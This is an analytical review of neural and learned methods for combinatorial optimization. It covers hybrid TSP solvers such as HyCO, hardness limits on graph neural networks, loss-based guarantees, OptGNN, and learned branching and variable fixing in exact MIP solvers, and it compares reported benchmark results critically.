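Suppose the policy adds less regret than the diffusion model at the start and more at the end, and the difference f − g rises continuously in between. Then L falls until f = g and rises afterwards, so there is exactly one best point to switch. Switching at that point gives lower expected regret than using either solver alone.

Those assumptions are hard to justify. Li, Chen and colleagues assume that the policy's total regret grows faster than linearly, based on results about other kinds of reinforcement learning, but their measurements on POMO are close to linear. For the diffusion model, they derive a bound that grows with the square root of the number of undecided variables. This does not match the formula for L. If the bound for m undecided variables is √m, then the bound for the last 36 of 100 is 6, whereas the proof uses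 √100 − √64 = 2.

The measurements support the assumptions better than the square-root bound does. When the diffusion model was given the beginning of an optimal tour, its regret fell roughly exponentially as that beginning got longer. Together with steady losses from the policy, this would give a single best switching point, provided the two curves cross. In practice, though, the diffusion model has to continue from the policy's choices, which may be worse.

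Since nobody can observe expected regret during a run, HyCO switches at the first step k where

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)) > H_{th} \quad \text{or} \quad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) > D_{th}$$

The first condition means the policy is uncertain, and the second means its preferences among its top candidates differ strongly from the diffusion model's preferences q. The thresholds H_th and D_th have to be set for each problem. After the switch, the diffusion model completes a tour from each of several likely next cities. HyCO also takes the next city from the best of these tours and uses the policy to complete a tour from there. It returns the shortest of all these tours.

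The table gives average gaps on random maps before and after 2-opt, a simple local search that replaces two edges of the tour whenever doing so shortens the tour.

| Solver | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 500 cities, with 2-opt | 1,000 cities, with 2-opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 15.62% | 15.38% | 7.37% | 6.67% |
| DIFUSCO | 9.41% | 9.14% | 1.68% | 1.66% |
| HyCO with POMO | 3.56% | 4.58% | 1.63% | 1.66% |
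| LEHD | 1.64% | 3.23% | 1.40% | 2.29% |
| HyCO with LEHD | 1.57% | 3.04% | 1.2% | 0.46% |

Without 2-opt, HyCO improves greatly on POMO, but POMO is a weak baseline here because it was trained on 200-city maps. HyCO's own diffusion model, run alone with 16 samples, reaches 4.58% on 500 cities. On these maps HyCO switches after about six cities on average, and with POMO the final tour came from the diffusion model in 127 of 128 cases, so most of the improvement comes from replacing POMO with the diffusion model. With 2-opt, HyCO's advantage over DIFUSCO almost disappears.

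LEHD is a much stronger policy. On 500 cities, it built all of the final tour except the one corrected step in 124 of 128 cases, and HyCO improved its gap only slightly. HyCO still kept a clear lead on 1,000 cities with 2-opt.

On 128 random graphs of 700 to 800 vertices, HyCO found independent sets averaging 42.38 vertices, compared with 39.05 for LwD and 44.97 for KaMIS, which puts HyCO 5.76% below KaMIS. In a separate test of the thresholds on 50 of these graphs, the gap was 9.81% at the standard settings. If both figures are right, the gap on the other 78 graphs must average about 3.2%, which is surprisingly far from 9.81% for graphs of the same type.

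Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem only compares averages, so it doesn't limit how bad HyCO's answer can be on a particular instance. HyCO can do worse than the policy alone, because the policy's original tour is not among the candidates. Adding that tour would prevent this with little extra computation, but the policy's own tour has no worst-case guarantee either.

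## Can a neural network carry a worst-case guarantee by itself?

A trained network is an algorithm. Its weights are fixed, and running it means adding, multiplying and applying simple functions in a set order. If the number of these steps grows polynomially with the size of the instance, the network is a polynomial-time algorithm, and the hardness results for such algorithms apply to it.

### What hardness results rule out

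If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-size network that works for all graph sizes can solve an NP-hard problem exactly on every instance. A separate network for each size might still do so, because training could take unlimited time and leave the weights holding information that no fast program could compute. Ruling this out requires the slightly stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-size circuits, which most theorists also believe. A circuit is a fixed sequence of operations for inputs of one length. Best-of-k sampling does not help either, because any randomised polynomial-time algorithm has an equivalent family of such circuits.

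The same reasoning applies to approximation. Coming within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest independent set is NP-hard, so no polynomial-size network can guarantee it on all graphs. But a network could in principle match the guarantees of fast classical algorithms, such as a factor of 2 for vertex cover or 0.878 for maximum cut.

Good test results are compatible with these limits because tests measure averages. With gaps between 0 and 1, an average gap of 0.1% still allows a gap of 50% on one instance in 500. If a solver fails badly on one instance in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random instances has a 90% chance of missing every failure. Instances that the test distribution never produces do not affect the average, and there are more than 10^368 ways to place edges among just 50 labelled vertices. The attack on NeuroSAT showed that such failures can occur on instances very close to ordinary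 ones.

### Graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

Graph networks also have limits that do not depend on P ≠ NP. A standard example, mentioned in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019), compares a ring of six vertices with two separate triangles. Suppose every vertex starts with the same vector. Every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, so the vectors remain equal to one another after any number of layers, and the network gives the same output for both graphs. But the largest independent set has three vertices in the ring and only two in the pair of triangles, so a network that predicts this size must be wrong on at least one of the graphs.

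A network that has to produce a solution does even worse on the ring. All six vertices get the same output, so it must select all of them or none. The only valid independent set it can return is the empty one, and the only valid vertex cover is all six vertices, twice the optimum of three. No such network can guarantee a ratio below 2 for vertex cover, and the simple matching algorithm already guarantees 2. Sato and colleagues (2019) proved approximation limits of this kind for graph networks whose vertices carry partial labels. For satisfiability, *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Karalias and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that a graph network can satisfy at least half as many clauses as the best assignment, which a simple randomised algorithm can also do.

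Mixed-integer programs, which solvers such as Gurobi and SCIP accept, cause the same difficulty. Such a program minimises a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A graph network takes it as input in the form of a graph with one vertex for each variable and one for each constraint. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, proved that some programs with a solution cannot be distinguished by any graph network from programs without one.

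The ring and the triangles lead to such a pair. Each vertex gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the two variables on every edge must add up to 1. Alternating 0 and 1 around the ring satisfies these constraints, but no assignment works on a triangle, because at least two of its three variables must be equal. Yet in both programs every variable appears in two constraints and every constraint contains two variables.

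The problem disappears if message passing eventually gives every variable and constraint a different label, or if each starts with a random number. Chen and colleagues proved that for any finite collection of such programs, some graph network can predict whether each has a solution, and can approximate its optimal value and an optimal solution. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the network, so it does not contradict the hardness results.

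However, labels can be hard to learn from. Loukas trained networks to detect whether a graph contains a ring of four vertices. The networks failed even on the training graphs when they had no labels, or labels that gave only each vertex's degree. They solved the task when each vertex had a fixed, unique label. When the labels changed from graph to graph, as random ones do, the networks did not generalise to new graphs.

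### How deep and wide must a network be?

Even with unique labels, what a graph network can compute depends on its number of layers and the length of its vectors. Loukas shows that such a network is equivalent to a group of computers, one at each vertex, that exchange messages along the edges. The network can compute anything an ordinary computer can if it has enough layers to cross the graph, its vectors can be as long as necessary, and each layer can compute any function.

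With vectors of fixed length, each message carries only a limited number of bits. Loukas uses a result by Censor-Hillel and colleagues to prove that on some graphs the network then needs at least about

$$\frac{n^2}{\log^2 n}$$

layers to find a maximum independent set, a minimum vertex cover or an optimal colouring. For 1,000 vertices this is roughly 10,000 layers, ignoring a constant factor. The bound holds even if each layer may compute for an exponentially long time.

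The proof uses graphs with two halves joined by very few edges, and the answer depends on how the edges in one half match up with those in the other. The connecting edges are a bottleneck because each half can have on the order of n² edges, and information about these has to pass through the few that connect the halves.

Some easy problems also need many layers. Approximating the shortest path between two vertices within any constant factor can take √n layers at fixed width, up to logarithmic factors, even when every vertex is within about log n steps of every other. In the experiment with rings of four, small networks classified all test graphs with up to 16 vertices correctly, but the best accuracy on the largest graphs, with about 40 vertices, was below 80%. Loukas cautions that training may have missed better weights, so the experiment cannot confirm the exact bounds.

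These bounds apply to the worst graphs and, for the NP-hard problems, to exact answers, so they do not explain why networks lose to greedy algorithms on typical graphs. But they rule out, without any assumption about whether P equals NP, a guarantee of optimality for shallow, narrow graph networks.

### Can training data cover the hard instances?

A network might also fail because its training set leaves out the hard instances. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that this omission is unavoidable when a fast program generates the instances together with their correct answers. They consider yes-or-no problems and assume NP ≠ coNP, which means some NP problems have "no" instances without short proofs.

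A program can generate examples for the question of whether a graph has an independent set of k vertices. It can create "yes" examples by choosing k vertices and never joining any two of them. To create "no" examples, it can divide the vertices into k − 1 groups, join every pair within a group, and add other edges at random. The groups are a short proof that the answer is "no", like the certificate for the eight-vertex graph. But if NP ≠ coNP, some "no" graphs have no short proof of any kind, and this program cannot produce them.

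Every program that generates labelled examples has this problem. Such a program makes its choices using a sequence of random bits, and anyone given those bits can rerun it and confirm that it produces this instance with this label. The bits are therefore a short proof of the answer, whether it is yes or no. Because every instance the program can generate has such a proof, classifying these instances cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. The limit remains if the program starts from a few examples labelled by a slow exact solver and changes them in ways that preserve the answer.

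Yehuda and colleagues tested this approach on the problem of deciding whether the results of one database query are always among the results of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of examples, and a program turned each into 99 more. Five networks trained on 15 million examples averaged 94.2% accuracy on new examples made in the same way. Accuracy was lower on a test set of all 537 million pairs of very short queries, where always answering "no" would be right more than 90% of the time. It was lower still on a set of long queries with an even balance of answers. Both sets also differed from the training data in query length, so the way the program generated examples may not explain the whole drop.

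The theorem applies only to generators that provide labels guaranteed to be correct. Reinforcement learning and the loss that Schuetz and colleagues use need no labels, so training can use any graph that a program can generate, including graphs whose optimum has no short proof. The theorem also doesn't cover labels from a heuristic, since they may be wrong. For example, when ReduMIS supplies a set of k vertices to train DIFUSCO, that set proves that the optimum is at least k but doesn't rule out a larger one.

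Training without labels removes this obstacle but not the others. The training graphs still come from some distribution, which may contain few hard ones, and the hardness results still apply to the trained network. Testing still requires known optima, or at least bounds on them.

### Guarantees from a low loss

A more modest aim is a guarantee that depends on how well the network has done on the graph in question. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, obtain one by treating the network's outputs as probabilities. Each vertex joins a random set S independently, with the probability that the network gives it. Let f(S) be the cost of the set, which must not be negative, and let β be a penalty larger than any possible cost. The loss is

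$$\ell = \mathbb{E}[f(S)] + \beta \cdot \Pr(S \text{ breaks the rules})$$

This is the average, over all random sets, of the cost plus any penalty. At least one set must score no more than the average. If ℓ is below β, that set must be valid, because breaking a constraint would add a penalty of at least β. Its cost is therefore at most ℓ.

The method of conditional expectation finds such a set deterministically. For each vertex in turn, it calculates the expected loss with the vertex in the set and with it left out. The current expected loss is a weighted average of these two values, so choosing the option with the lower value never increases it. Once every vertex has been decided, the result is a valid set with a cost of at most ℓ.

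The same argument gives a guarantee for the independent-set loss L of Schuetz and colleagues, with P = 2. −L is the average number of vertices in the random set minus twice the average number of edges inside it. For some set, the number of vertices minus twice the number of edges is at least −L, and deleting one end of each edge leaves an independent set of at least −L vertices. On the eight-vertex graph where degree greedy fails, suppose the network gives a, b and c a probability of 0.95 and the other five vertices 0.02. Then L is about −2.38, which guarantees an independent set of three vertices, the optimum, because the size must be a whole number. If training gets stuck at greedy's answer, L is −2 and the guarantee is only two vertices.

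Users therefore check this guarantee on each instance after the network has run. No theorem ensures in advance that the loss will be low on a new graph. The guarantee also does not limit the gap to the optimum. Users can count the vertices in the resulting set, but the loss does not indicate how many more might be possible. The guarantee is useful in practice because it ensures that turning probabilities into a solution cannot make the result worse than the bound given by the loss.

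Karalias and Loukas tested the method on the maximum clique problem, which is equivalent to maximum independent set with edges and non-edges swapped. On graphs from Twitter, networks with the same architecture but standard losses returned invalid answers for at least 78% of instances, while the new loss and extraction procedure always gave valid ones. On hard RB graphs, the network's cliques reached 79.9% of the reference size in 0.46 seconds per graph, while a greedy heuristic's reached 81.6% in 0.02 seconds. On graphs up to three times as large as those in training, the network's cliques fell to 73.5% of the reference size and the greedy heuristic's rose to 82.9%.

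### OptGNN and semidefinite programming

For maximum cut, semidefinite programming can supply both a solution and an upper bound on the optimum. It gives each vertex i a vector v_i of length 1, instead of one of two sides, and maximises

$$Z = \sum_{(i,j)\in E} \frac{1 - v_i \cdot v_j}{2}$$

An ordinary cut is a special case in which all vectors point in one of two opposite directions, so the largest possible Z is at least the size of the maximum cut. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm turns the vectors into a cut by drawing a random plane through the origin and separating the vertices by which side their vectors lie on. If the vectors at the two ends of an edge form an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π. This is at least 0.878 times the edge's contribution to Z, so the cut contains at least 0.878Z edges on average.

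For a triangle, the best vectors point 120 degrees apart. Each edge contributes 0.75, so Z is 2.25. A random plane separates the ends of each edge with probability 2/3, so the average cut is two edges, which is also the maximum.

One way to increase Z is to move every vector away from its neighbours and then restore its length:

$$v_i \leftarrow \text{normalise}\Big(v_i - \eta \sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j\Big)$$

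where η is the step size. Each vertex needs only its neighbours' vectors, so this is message passing. OptGNN, the network that Yau and colleagues designed, replaces the fixed rule with a trainable matrix in every layer, which combines v_i with the sum of its neighbours' vectors. One choice of matrices reproduces the rule above exactly. The starting vectors are random, so the network can tell a ring of six from two triangles.

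Yau and colleagues extend this to all problems that ask for an assignment satisfying as many constraints as possible. They prove that, for some weights, a network with polynomially many layers comes as close as desired to the optimum of the semidefinite program. Their claim that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better approximation ratio on these problems depends on the unique games conjecture. The limits Gamarnik derived from the overlap gap property do not apply to this construction, because its depth grows with the instance.

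However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. It also uses a number of layers proportional to Φ⁴/ε⁴, where Φ is the size of the instance's description and ε is the allowed error. For a graph with 1,000 edges, Φ⁴ is around 10¹² or more. The networks that Yau and colleagues train use much shorter vectors than the theorem requires. Maximising Z with such short vectors is NP-hard, and they liken training OptGNN to training any other graph network. A trained OptGNN may therefore stop at a Z smaller than the maximum cut. The rounded cut still has at least 0.878Z edges on average, but this may be less than 0.878 times the maximum cut.

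A second theorem shows that, with polynomially many training instances, the average training loss is close to the expected loss on new instances from the same distribution. This does not ensure that the loss is low, or that it is similar on every instance.

The most useful guarantee comes from an upper bound that Yau and colleagues calculate from the network's vectors after each run. Such bounds have a simple form for maximum cut. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, choose any number λ_i for each vertex. Then

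$$\text{maximum cut} \;\leq\; \frac{m}{2} + \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i - n\mu}{4}$$

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix after adding the numbers λ_i along its diagonal. (The adjacency matrix has a 1 for every pair of vertices that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair.) The inequality holds for any choice of λ_i, so bad suggestions from a network make the bound looser but never false. For the triangle with every λ_i equal to 0, μ is −1 and the bound is 2.25. Since a cut has a whole number of edges, this proves that two is the maximum.

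Such a bound, together with a cut that the network has found, certifies how far that cut can be from the maximum for that instance. On random graphs with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges, OptGNN's bounds differed by about 20 from those of the exact semidefinite program. The maximum cut of such a graph has at least 500 edges, so the difference is at most about 4% of the maximum. The network took 0.02 seconds and the semidefinite program took 0.5 seconds with a general-purpose package, though a specialised solver might be faster.

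OptGNN's cuts were good but slightly smaller than Gurobi's. On random graphs of 400 to 500 vertices, OptGNN cut an average of 16,387 edges in 0.225 seconds, while Gurobi cut 16,477 with a limit of 0.1 seconds. The greedy baseline cut only 8,622. The maximum cut in random graphs this dense contains only slightly more than half the edges, so assigning vertices to sides at random should cut well over 10,000, and beating the greedy baseline is not much evidence for the network.

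On satisfiability formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses, OptGNN left an average of 4.5 clauses unsatisfied after 0.01 seconds. Gradient descent on the same loss, without learned weights, left 6.9 unsatisfied after 6.8 seconds. Training thus made the method faster and more accurate, but WalkSAT, a classical local search, left only 0.9 unsatisfied after 0.01 seconds.

### Building the constraints into the output

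Penalties for violating constraints are awkward to tune, and a network trained with them may still put much of its probability on invalid sets. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) avoids penalties by making the network output a weighted average of valid solutions. An algorithm then splits this average back into valid solutions and their weights.

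Suppose the task is to choose exactly two of four items, and the network outputs (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2). The algorithm takes the two largest entries, which are items 1 and 2, and gives this pair the largest weight that leaves a valid remainder, 0.6. It rescales the remainder to (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0.5) and repeats the process. The final result is

$$(0.9,\,0.6,\,0.3,\,0.2) = 0.6\,\{1,2\} + 0.2\,\{1,3\} + 0.1\,\{1,4\} + 0.1\,\{3,4\}$$

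where each pair stands for a list with 1 for the chosen items and 0 for the others. If the four pairs are worth 5, 8, 4 and 6, their weighted average is 5.6. At least one pair must be worth 5.6 or more, and the program returns the best, worth 8. Training uses the weighted average F(x) as its objective, where x is the network's output. This works because the weights change smoothly with x almost everywhere.

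Rounding guarantees a solution worth at least F(x) for every network output x, even without training. But F(x) is the network's own score, which may be very low if the network is untrained. As with the 2020 method, the guarantee does not bound the solution's distance from the optimum.

The method needs a fast way to find the best valid solution when each item has a fixed value. This is easy when the task is to choose k items, since the k most valuable are the best, and for spanning trees, which connect all the vertices of a graph without forming a cycle. For independent sets, this step is the original NP-hard problem. Karalias and colleagues therefore use looser constraints, which require only that the numbers assigned to the two ends of each edge add up to at most 1. These constraints allow corner points that are not independent sets. On the eight-vertex graph, for instance, giving every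 vertex 1/2 satisfies them and scores 4, while the largest independent set has three vertices.

One option is to give such points a value of zero, and another is to add constraints that exclude some of them. With a value of zero, the rounding guarantee still holds, but it is trivial if the decomposition contains no useful independent set. For the TSP, choosing an easy set of constraints makes the objective harder to optimise.

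The main experiments are on maximum coverage, the task of choosing k groups that together cover as much value as possible. The method often beat other neural solvers, and it beat the classical greedy algorithm on some random instances. On networks of Twitch streamers, all the learned methods that did not optimise further on the test instance did poorly. The greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds whichever group covers the most new value, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. None of the learned solvers has a comparable guarantee.

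Karalias and colleagues also checked how much the network contributes to UCOM2, an earlier solver that extracts its answers with a greedy form of conditional expectation. On random instances where the solver had to choose 50 of 500 groups, the fast version of UCOM2 covered an average value of 44,209 in 0.74 seconds. When they replaced the network's output with zeros, it covered 44,312 in 0.09 seconds. On these instances, the network added running time without improving on what the extraction procedure found alone.

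## What is kept when a learned component guides an exact solver?

An exact solver makes many decisions that affect how long it runs but not what it returns. Kimiaei, Kungurtsev and Olimba (2025), in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers*, review ways to hand such decisions to a trained model without losing the guarantee of an optimal answer. The model has no guarantee of its own, but the solver still provides one if the model only influences the order of the work.

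### Branch and bound on a small example

Most exact solvers for integer programs use branch and bound, the method Concorde applies to tours. We can follow it on the eight-vertex graph where degree greedy fails. In that graph, v is joined to a, b and c, each of which is joined to all four vertices of a clique. Each vertex has a variable that is 1 if the vertex is in the independent set and 0 otherwise. For each edge, the variables of its two endpoints may sum to at most 1, and the goal is to maximise the sum of all eight variables.

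The solver first allows fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program (LP). The best fractional solution assigns 1/2 to every vertex, so the upper bound is 4.

The solver then picks a fractional variable and splits the problem into two smaller ones, called nodes of the search tree. Suppose it picks a. If a = 1, then v and the clique members must be 0, and the LP returns {a, b, c}, which has three vertices. If a = 0, the LP's optimum gives the other seven vertices 1/2 each, for a total of 3.5. A set has a whole number of vertices, so no set in this node has more than three, and the solver discards the node. The solver has now proved that 3 is the optimum using three nodes, counting the original problem.

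Starting with v takes longer. Suppose the solver already has the greedy algorithm's two-vertex set. The bounds are 3 for v = 1 and 3.5 for v = 0, so it cannot discard either half. If it works on v = 0 next and splits on a, it finds {a, b, c} and finishes after five nodes. If it works on v = 1 first and splits on a clique member, it needs seven nodes.

All three searches give the same answer because each split covers every possible solution, and the solver discards a node only when a valid bound proves that it contains nothing better than the best solution found so far. Neither fact depends on how the variable is chosen, so even random choices would eventually lead to the optimum. The discarded nodes and their bounds form a certificate of optimality.

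### Learning where to branch

Strong branching is a classical rule that tests each candidate variable before choosing one. It solves the LPs for both halves and multiplies the two improvements in the bound:

$$\text{score}_j = \big(z - z_j^{0}\big)\big(z - z_j^{1}\big)$$

where z is the current bound and the other two terms are the bounds after setting variable j to 0 and to 1. The search trees are usually small, but solving two LPs per candidate at every node is slow. Solvers therefore often estimate the improvements from earlier splits on the same variable, called pseudocosts. SCIP's default rule mostly uses these estimates and tests only variables with too little history.

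In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gasse and colleagues trained a graph network to predict which variable strong branching would pick, instead of running strong branching itself. On a GPU, the network beat SCIP's default rule on four kinds of problem and also worked on larger instances than it was trained on. Gupta and colleagues later found that the default rule was faster when the same networks ran on a CPU.

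Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, tested how much of the network is necessary by replacing its 64,000 parameters with a formula that has at most about 2,000 coefficients. The table gives average solving times. If some of the 100 instances were not solved within an hour, the number solved is in brackets. Set covering is the task of choosing the collection of groups with the lowest total weight that together contain every item.

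| Branching rule | Set covering, medium | Set covering, large | Independent set, medium | Independent set, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 60 s | 1,281 s (65) | 113 s | 1,173 s (41) |
| Strong branching | 1,027 s (70) | 3,600 s (0) | 2,999 s (14) | 3,600 s (0) |
| Graph network on a CPU | 125 s | 3,250 s (19) | 105 s | 1,982 s (20) |
| Graph network on a GPU | 48 s | 1,515 s (63) | 86 s | 1,818 s (20) |
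| Formula trained on small instances | 40 s | 1,196 s (69) | 67 s | 974 s (34) |
| Formula trained on the same size | 41 s | 1,205 s (67) | 45 s | 500 s (40) |

On medium set covering, the graph network needed fewer nodes than the formula trained on small instances (1,932 versus 2,337), yet it took longer even with a GPU. The network builds the same tree on either processor, so the extra 77 seconds on a CPU come entirely from running it more slowly. Runs with the network also used 5 to 15 times as much memory as SCIP.

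The network transferred poorly to large independent-set instances, solving about half as many as SCIP's default rule. Training the formula on instances of the right size roughly halved its solving time on these large instances. The formula was then more than twice as fast as the default rule on average, although the default rule solved one more instance.

These comparisons use a restricted version of SCIP that adds cuts only at the start and never restarts. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025), a study of branching by reinforcement learning, uses the same restrictions. It also argues that solving time is the only fair way to compare a learned rule with SCIP's own, because SCIP's rules trigger other steps that strengthen the problem, which reduces the number of nodes but takes time.

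More recent methods also learn which node to process next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, introduce Seq-BnB, which bases both decisions on a record of the search so far. Its training examples include situations that resulted from its own earlier decisions, because a policy trained only on an expert's searches soon reaches situations those searches didn't cover. Without these examples, solving combinatorial auctions took 18.2 seconds instead of 10.6.

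Seq-BnB needed the fewest nodes of all the practical methods in the comparison, but its running time did not fall in proportion. On large independent-set instances, it used about a fifth as many nodes as a version of Gasse and colleagues' network with a classical rule for choosing nodes, yet it was only 10% faster. On large auction instances, it used fewer than half as many nodes but took 28% longer. The main comparison leaves out SCIP's default branching rule, so it does not show whether Seq-BnB would save time for an ordinary SCIP user.

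### Why better imitation can make a solver slower

Researchers usually judge networks that imitate strong branching by how often they pick the same variable as strong branching. In *LLM4Branch*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a rule that does badly on this measure but works well in a solver. They had a language model write short scoring programs and tuned each program's few parameters to reduce the number of search nodes, using only eight training instances per problem.

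For independent set, the resulting program agreed with strong branching 24.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the graph network. On medium instances, the program took 62 seconds on average, while the network took 119 on a CPU and SCIP's default rule took 147. The program solved 39 of 80 hard instances within an hour, compared with 27 for the default rule and 15 for the network. When Hou and colleagues instead selected programs for agreement with strong branching, agreement rose to 39.4%, but average time on easy instances rose from 10.9 to 45.2 seconds. They also report that programs developed for one kind of problem tend to work well on others.

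One reason is that strong branching looks only one step ahead. On the eight-vertex graph, splitting on a lowers the bound from 4 to 3 in one half and to 3.5 in the other, for a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Splitting on a clique member lowers the bound to 2 and 3.5, for a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Strong branching therefore chooses a clique member, as would a network that imitated it perfectly. The search then needs at least five nodes, whereas three are enough if the solver starts with a.

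The difference can grow exponentially with the number of variables, according to a result by Dey and colleagues that Cheng and Basu (2026) cite in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*. Cheng and Basu also prove that imitation can fail even where strong branching does well. They construct instances that strong branching solves with at most 2n + 1 nodes, but a learned rule can need at least 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes even if all its scores are within ε of the true ones, however small ε is. For n = 30, that is 61 nodes versus more than two billion. The solver uses only the top-scoring variable, so when several variables have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one it picks.

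Differing from strong branching on even a few choices can also make the search tree much larger. In another family of instances, strong branching makes n choices, and a rule that differs on k of them can need at least 2^(k+1)·n/7 nodes, which is almost 8,800 for n = 30 and k = 10. Cheng and Basu stress that these are worst cases and do not contradict good results on particular kinds of instance. They recommend training directly for small trees, as Hou and colleagues do.

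### Choosing cuts and guiding satisfiability solvers

A cut is an extra constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional solution violates. In a triangle, the LP gives each vertex 1/2, for a total of 1.5, although an independent set can contain only one of the three. Requiring the three variables to add up to at most 1 removes the fractional solution without excluding any independent set.

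Cheng and Basu cite a proof that, for a graph made of m separate triangles, branch and bound without cuts needs at least 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes, whatever order it uses. With 30 triangles, this is again more than two billion. Rounding the bounds down, as in the eight-vertex example, would only halve the number. No branching rule, however well trained, can make up for the missing cuts here, but with one cut per triangle the solver finishes at the first node.

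Adding every available cut would make the LPs slow to solve, so solvers have to choose, and a network can learn to do so. The answer remains exact because the solver has already established that every candidate cut is valid. A common training signal is how far each cut lowers the bound, but Cheng and Basu show that this measure can lead to poor choices. In one of their examples, choosing 180 cuts this way leads to a search with at least 6.3 million nodes. Choosing 180 different cuts by a simpler measure, their distance from the fractional solution, leads to a search with at most 361 nodes. Both searches use strong branching to choose variables.

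Satisfiability solvers stay exact under learned guidance for a similar reason. These solvers tentatively give a variable a value, work out what follows, and continue until they reach a solution or a contradiction. From each contradiction they derive a new clause that follows logically from the formula, so adding it cannot remove a solution. A network can suggest which variable to try next, and a poor suggestion only slows the search. Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, used a version of NeuroSAT to predict which variables were likely to be involved in a proof that no solution exists. With these predictions, the solver MiniSat solved 10% more problems from a 2018 competition within the time limit.

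### Exact answers can take exponential time

Exactness puts no limit on running time, and Concorde's can vary widely. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) notes that Concorde has solved benchmark instances with up to 85,900 cities. However, some much smaller instances are far harder for it.

Concorde uses a model that Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson published in 1954. The model has a variable for every road and requires a tour to use exactly two roads at each city. Separate loops would also satisfy this rule, so subtour constraints require at least two chosen roads between any group of cities and the rest. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of cities, so a solver adds a constraint only when its current solution violates it. Vercesi and Buchanan (2024), in *The Dantzig-Fulkerson-Johnson TSP formulation is easy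 to solve for few subtour constraints*, note that relatively few are usually enough to prove that a tour is optimal.

*TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, November 2026), however, constructs instances for which the model needs exponentially many constraints. With too few, it returns separate loops that are shorter in total than the shortest tour. For one family, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct road, the number of constraints needed grows at least in proportion to φ^(n/2), where n is the number of cities and φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 cities this is about 28 billion, ignoring a constant factor.

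A better branching rule would not avoid this, because a solver that uses only subtour constraints and branching needs all of these constraints, regardless of order. Concorde also uses other kinds of cut, so the theorem does not prove Concorde must be slow. But when Vercesi and Buchanan ran it on instances of this type with cities in a plane, its solving time grew exponentially.

In the new instances, the LP bound is very close to the optimum, so a loose bound does not explain the slow runs. Someone who can accept a tiny gap might therefore get a certificate long before Concorde finishes. A loose bound might explain an earlier case, which Hougardy and Zhong describe in their dataset *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2024). In that family, the ratio between the shortest tour and the LP bound approaches 4/3, and Concorde needed over a million times as long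 for one 200-city instance as for ordinary instances of similar size. Fravel and colleagues suggest, but have not established, another possible cause of slow proofs, based on their own hard 20-city instances. They suggest that many tours may be almost equally short, and that Concorde has to rule out all the better-looking alternatives.

### Fixing variables from a prediction

A network can also save more time by removing part of the problem. Nair and colleagues introduced one such method, neural diving, in *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020). A network predicts the values of the integer variables. The method then fixes some of the variables at their predicted values and passes the smaller remaining problem to an ordinary solver.

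Suppose a network predicts with high confidence that v belongs in the independent set of the eight-vertex graph. With v fixed at 1, the solver quickly finds an independent set of two vertices and proves that it is optimal. The proof is correct for the smaller problem, but fixing v has excluded the true optimum, the graph's only independent set of three vertices, and the solver cannot detect this. In problems with stricter constraints, a wrong value can also leave no valid solution.

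Predict-and-search, a method from Han and colleagues (2023), allows some of the predictions to be wrong. If x̂ is the predicted solution, the solver may search all solutions that satisfy

$$\sum_{i:\,\hat{x}_i = 0} x_i + \sum_{i:\,\hat{x}_i = 1} (1 - x_i) \le \Delta$$

The left side counts the variables that differ from the prediction, and Δ is the maximum number of changes allowed. This constraint defines a trust region. If the network predicts v and one clique member, reaching the optimum {a, b, c} requires removing two vertices and adding three, so the trust region contains it when Δ = 5 but not when Δ = 4. Users do not know the necessary Δ in advance, and a larger Δ leaves the solver more to search.

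After finishing in the trust region, the solver can restore exactness by searching the rest of the problem, where at least Δ + 1 variables differ from the prediction. If the first search has found a good solution, the second can use it to discard nodes sooner. With both searches, the prediction affects only the running time, but the second search may take as long as solving the original problem would have. A solver that skips the second search should not report the bound from the trust region as a bound for the whole problem.

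Large neighbourhood search starts with a valid solution and repeatedly frees some of its variables for a solver to improve while keeping the others fixed. A network can choose which variables to free. The solution never gets worse, but the search can get stuck on a suboptimal one. On the eight-vertex graph, the greedy solution differs from {a, b, c} in five variables, so freeing four or fewer at a time cannot improve it.

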